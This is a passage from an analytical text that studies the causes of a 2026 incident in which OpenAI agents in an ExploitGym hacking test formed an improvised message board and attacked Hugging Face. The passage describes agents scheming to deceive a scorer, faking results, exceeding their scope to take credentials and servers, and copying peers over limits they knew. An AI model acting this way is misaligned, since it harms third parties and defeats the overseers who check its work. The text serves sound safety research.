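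The orchestrator can also plan around feedback it expects during the week. If it wants a high score, withholding the score may make it stop requesting compute, even though no score reinforced a request that week. Timing can help distinguish planning from reinforcement. A planner that expects a score can ask for compute on Monday morning, before receiving any feedback, while reinforcement during the week can only have an effect after at least one response. The engineer should therefore record the first request separately from later ones, and test what the agents expect as well as what they receive.

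The repair may have to address both causes. Hiding the goal could reduce the excess this week, but the model would still tend to plan for extra compute whenever it learned the goal some other way. Changing the training score would help only with the next version of the model. A company that rents its model from a developer usually cannot train the comparison copy. It can still test the present cause, but to test the historical one, it needs the developer to run the experiment or release checkpoints from before and after the relevant training, as the developers of OLMo 3 did.

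## The 2026 Hugging Face incident as a case for attribution

In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. They acquired credentials, private data and control of servers, none of which anyone had told them to get. Most experiments on groups of agents measure task success or ethics, whereas this incident shows agents acquiring access. To explain it, OpenAI had the model, its training records and the traces. But the incident is a single event without a control group, so any explanation has to rest on what the agents wrote, what OpenAI found in its training records, and a few sudden changes during the incident.

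### From a request for help to an attack

In each task of the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to use a specified flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string, the flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) with no internet access and some of OpenAI's usual safeguards off. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

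Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible because the flaw they named gave no way to reach the flag. On the evening of July 8, an agent with one of these tasks noticed that other sandboxes were using the same internal software service. It left a request for help there, where other agents could read it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board.

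The agents could soon work out the correct flag for any task. But they concluded from the published ExploitGym paper that an automated scorer would also read their transcripts and fail them for using the wrong method. They began looking for ways to deceive the scorer, and some turned to Hugging Face for clues about how the scorer worked. On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, agents got private files from the company's servers and then began running commands on those servers. According to OpenAI's technical report, they also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13.

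The scorer that the agents feared did not exist, because OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag. Agents that already had the flag could have submitted it and passed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this "a failed metagame", because the agents reasoned at length about their grader and gained nothing from it.

### The available records

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the board's 1.2 million entries, most of them file fragments. To check for gaps, they drew 100 messages at random and traced 93 to the exact action that posted them and six more to a likely author, so they probably missed few of the agents that used the board.

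They could not rerun the main model with one message removed to see whether its behavior changed, because OpenAI had deactivated the model. The scope they agreed on with OpenAI also excluded how training had produced the behavior.

GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, did most of the transcript reading. The investigators caught it making errors and found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which could make the agent's reasons sound better than they were. One researcher jokingly called the process a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*.

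Some agents had altered their own records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contain faked results. The fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were all small, obvious tests of ways to fool the scorer, but the team could not rule out subtler ones.

The choice of transcripts may be a bigger problem for finding causes than the fakes. Nearly all the transcripts come from agents that used the board, and the investigators had no sample of the other agents for comparison. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than about 6 percent of them used the board.

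### The reasons that agents gave

The most direct evidence about planning is what the agents wrote. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents tag the reasons, sometimes more than one per agent, given by 100 agents that joined the attack on the morning of July 11, during the hour when the most agents joined.

| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
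| Find task solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore an opportunity | 44 |
| Follow an assignment or a division of labor | 25 |
| Reset the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

At least 63 of the 66 agents that aimed to get infrastructure or credentials must also have mentioned the scorer. So these agents apparently had instrumental aims, unlike a subagent in the support firm that has information only about its own queue. Every agent also had its own complete task, so each could have been a planner.

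These counts are weaker evidence about causes than they seem. The investigators did not have time to check the tags carefully, and they give no figures for agents that knew about the attack and stayed out. If 97 percent of those agents were also interested in the scorer, that interest would not explain who joined. Because all 100 agents had been reading the same board, some may also have copied the group's justification along with its behavior, and might have joined without that reason.

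*Deviant Machines* (2026) compares the published accounts and concludes that the agents' motive is contested, although no one disputes whose agents they were. Hugging Face inferred that the agents were after stored solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that most wanted to understand the scorer, and OpenAI reports that most already had the correct flag. These are all planning accounts, but they predict different behavior. An agent that wants a solution should stop once it has one. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), which describes a reproduction of the incident, mentions later reports that agents kept probing Hugging Face after they had obtained the answer key. Continued probing fits an interest in the scorer better than a search for solutions, though it would also fit a habit of exploring whatever is within reach.

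One episode resembles the useless-resource test. An agent that had made itself a coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the machines running the ExploitGym software, so it assigned other agents to look for a link. After they found none, the coordinator seemed to lose interest in the attack, as we would expect if its behavior came from planning. But its transcript ends soon afterward, so it may instead have run out of budget.

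Other evidence is harder to explain as planning. Wijk and colleagues write that agents often had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help them and hoped to find something interesting to share. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were pursuing access that might be useful to the group.

Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs. One had a very large budget left but believed that, because it had already seen its flag, the scorer would disqualify it anyway. It concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This explains why the agent thought it had little to lose, but an agent that cared only about its own score would still have had no reason to volunteer. By contrast, the agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment canceled its own attempt minutes before submitting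 it, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

Researchers could test the planning explanation fairly easily by rerunning the evaluation in a secure environment and truthfully telling the agents that the scorer checks only the flag. Information about the scorer would then be useless to any agent that already had its flag. If such agents submitted their flags and stopped, planning around the scorer was probably driving the search for access, but if they kept collecting credentials, the search had some other cause.

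### Assigned work and borrowed goals

These agents soon divided the work among themselves, which nobody at OpenAI had done for them. On July 9, the board's founder handed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent became the coordinator and began giving out assignments, which other agents often split up and passed on.

While it was active, the coordinator sent about 10 percent of all assignments on the board. Its share was close to 20 percent at first and fell to about 5 percent by July 11. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled, 9 had received work that traced back to it. Because the sample was small, the true share of agents that received such work could be from about 17 to 48 percent.

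An agent could also receive an assignment from the coordinator without joining the attack because of it. Most of the coordinator's assignments were about making cheating look legitimate to the scorer. The founder had started the search for Hugging Face credentials, and other agents led the attack. The coordinator therefore influenced the attack mostly indirectly, through the projects that led to it.

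Only 25 of the 100 joiners cited an assignment or a division of labor, and at least 22 of those 25 also mentioned the scorer. For these agents, assigned work and planning were compatible explanations, because an agent can accept a task from another agent when it thinks the task will help with its own.

Individual messages may have mattered more than the division of work. OpenAI describes an agent that wanted to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems but paused because its instructions covered only the ExploitGym software. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorization and continued. In the AI Organizations study, ethical limits seemed to get lost when a manager left them out of an assignment. In the Hugging Face incident, the agent knew the limit but set it aside when an agent with no authority over it told it to proceed.

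Messages could also restrain agents. One agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent complied. Some agents declined to take part in the attack, but the rest carried on without them, much as Shen and colleagues saw in their simulated firms. Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts very rarely changed what agents did. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none tried.

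*OpenAI-HuggingFace* divides the incident into four steps: an agent writes to shared infrastructure when it shouldn't, an agent asks others for help, agents post solutions and attack tools, and an agent uses one of those tools to get out and reach the answer key. Some of these steps are fairly mild on their own, so a test for one kind of misbehavior in one agent's run could miss the danger of the whole sequence. This supports part of the decomposition explanation, since no single agent had to carry out every step. But the agents at the last step could see that they were attacking another company, so the division of work did not hide the harm from them.

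Anderson, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation before the two full investigations appeared, thinks the group made its members' misbehavior worse. In the written reasoning that OpenAI had published by then, agents cited their peers' participation as a reason to continue. He also points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually receptive to what they read there.

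He also argues that when one copy of a model goes wrong, other copies in the same situation are likely to do the same. If so, 700 agents joining the attack is much weaker evidence of social influence than 700 independent decisions would be, because many of the agents might have made the same choice without seeing another agent make it.

### What training had rewarded

OpenAI explains the agents' behavior largely by training feedback. It searched its training records and found cases in which the research model, or others involved, had earned rewards by cheating. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way into where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Another had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but its tools could not set the time. It gained administrator rights on its machine, changed the time and succeeded.

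The timestamp case is similar to the behavior that needs explaining, because the agent acquired access as a means to an end and training then reinforced what it had done. But nobody showed that the cryptocurrency mining in *Let It Flow* had increased the reward.

OpenAI also measured trends during a training run that contributed to the research model. Agents probed off-limits parts of their environment more and more often. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. One would expect this pattern if training reinforced communication that helped agents succeed and had little effect on the rest, though OpenAI did not test that interpretation.

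The company believes the communication began as a generalization from multi-agent training. It trains its models to delegate work and exchange information through an official collaboration tool, and in rare cases agents without the tool improvised their own channel. The company had also trained the research model to be persistent and good at collaborating.

This is better evidence than a rising trend alone, because OpenAI can point to particular rewards. But OpenAI searched the records after the incident, using monitors it had tuned to find the kinds of behavior that had just occurred. A model that becomes more skilled during training might also probe more often because it finds more openings. Probing could also have become more common along with persistence, which OpenAI was rewarding on purpose. Training a second copy of the model without the rewards for cheating would help separate these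 possibilities, but OpenAI does not report doing so.

Anderson also asks whether the agents collaborated because training as subagents taught them to defer to other agents, or because they learned more generally that cooperating gets results. He would find the general strategy more worrying, presumably because removing the subagent training would not remove it. He notes that the behavior is not unique to OpenAI's models, since the UK AI Security Institute reports that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. But he thinks Anthropic probably does similar subagent training, so this case cannot settle which explanation is right.

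### Impossible tasks and weaker safeguards

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had answered correctly before the incident. These 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were thus nearly 50 times as likely to discuss a previously unsolved task as a solved one.

Impossible tasks could well have driven agents to look for another way to pass. Agents in *Instrumental Choices* also took far more shortcuts when the official route was blocked. But the number of unsolved tasks doesn't show how many were impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks cannot be solved through the named flaw. If they are right, models must have passed some of those tasks by other means, and some of the 7 percent still unsolved on the board may also have been impossible to solve through the named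 flaw.

How long agents work also complicates the comparison. OpenAI gave its agents different amounts of reasoning effort, and those given more effort were more likely to use the board. An agent that can't solve its task keeps working, which gives it more chances to come across the board, even if being stuck doesn't make it more willing to cheat. To separate the effect of being stuck from the effect of working longer, OpenAI could compare agents on solvable and unsolvable tasks after the same number of steps. It could also give agents an approved way to report that a task is broken.

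After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often agents compromise infrastructure outside their ExploitGym task. When it replaced the lightweight research setup with the software and standing instructions that its customers' agents use, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 in preliminary experiments.

Unlike the evidence from transcripts, this result comes from an experiment. It suggests that training alone is not enough to make a model attack infrastructure at the usual rate. The feedback explanation may still be right, because the training and the weak instructions could both have been necessary, like the goal and the missing return rule in the support firm. The experiment changed the software and the instructions together, so it does not show which of them mattered. OpenAI says only that the rate "can" fall this much, and does not give the underlying counts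 or name the model it tested.

### Three natural experiments

In a natural experiment, an outside event changes part of a system, and researchers compare what happens before and after. Three such events occurred around the attack on Hugging Face.

#### The board returned after a wipe

Agents had been using an earlier message board since May, during training. On July 4, their activity crashed the software service that hosted it. Two days later, OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased all the messages. OpenAI also removed some credentials and blocked some of the routes agents had used. Yet on July 8, agents in the new evaluation created two boards about five hours apart. The agent that created the larger board had no information about the other one.

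This makes it unlikely that any one message or founder was necessary. If the founder of the main board had never posted, the smaller board would still have existed, and other agents might have started more. The wipe left the tasks and the shared service in place, and it could not remove anything the model had learned. According to OpenAI, the research model had trained while the earlier board was in use. Its agents may have set up a new board because of that training, because they were stuck, or both. Running a checkpoint from before May on the same tasks would help distinguish these causes, although an older checkpoint might also be less capable of building a board.

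*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) later recreated the situation with control conditions. A single line in the agents' configuration that listed a shared message board was enough to start them coordinating on it. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference from the "mirror" control condition (p = 0.0003), but this calculation assumes that the agents were independent, and they read one another's messages. In July, the founders also had to work out that they could communicate, so the replication is better evidence about why agents use a board they know of than about why they create one. It is also evidence only about coordination, which is one step toward acquiring access.

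What earlier agents leave behind can also affect what later agents do. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had stored in the software service and used them to regain administrator access. As with the support firm's growing budget, the effects of earlier runs remained in the environment, so replacing the agents and even the model did not remove them.

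#### Participation jumped after a breakthrough

Early on July 11, an agent confirmed that it could read private files on a Hugging Face server. The share of agents taking part in the attack then rose quickly from about 20 percent to over 90 percent among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, though some took part only briefly. Of all 1,200 agents that used the board, about 58 percent joined the attack.

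Planning would explain the jump, since access to Hugging Face had suddenly become much more likely to produce results. But the breakthrough also led agents to organize the attack. One posted an alert and set up a place on the board to coordinate, and others began assigning roles. As more agents joined, those still deciding could see that most of their peers had already joined. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI had also launched more agents on July 10 and 11, and many sandboxes restarted around midnight.

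The transcripts might allow a finer comparison, because they show roughly when each agent read the news of the breakthrough. If agents joined soon after reading it, before they had received an assignment or seen many others join, that would be evidence for planning. They would be compared with agents that were active in the same hour but had not yet read the news. Even then, the agents that read the board most closely might also be the most inclined to join. An experiment that delayed the news for randomly chosen agents would avoid this problem.

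#### Activity fell when many agents stopped together

At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same time, and activity fell. GPT-5.6 Sol had identified eleven agents as the most important coordinators of the attack, and all of them were gone by early that morning. One possible interpretation is that the attack depended on these coordinators.

But so many ordinary agents also stopped that the number of messages would have fallen even if the others had carried on as before. The number of messages per remaining agent would be more informative. The attack had also revealed little about the scorer, so the agents may already have been losing interest. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended the runs, but the investigators do not know the cause. An outside cause would make the event more useful as an experiment, because the agents' behavior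 would not have determined which of them stopped.

OpenAI's timeline also shows that the attack outlasted these coordinators. On the afternoon of July 12, agents were still collecting credentials from Hugging Face's systems in four cloud regions, and early the next day they copied source code. The remaining agents therefore did not need the original coordinators to keep the attack going for another day, although they could still use the tools and credentials accumulated on the board. By July 13, another agent was coordinating a new attack on OpenAI's software service and probably what remained of the one on Hugging Face. Rerunning the incident in a contained environment and stopping only the coordinators would show how much the attack depended on them and how quickly other agents took their place.
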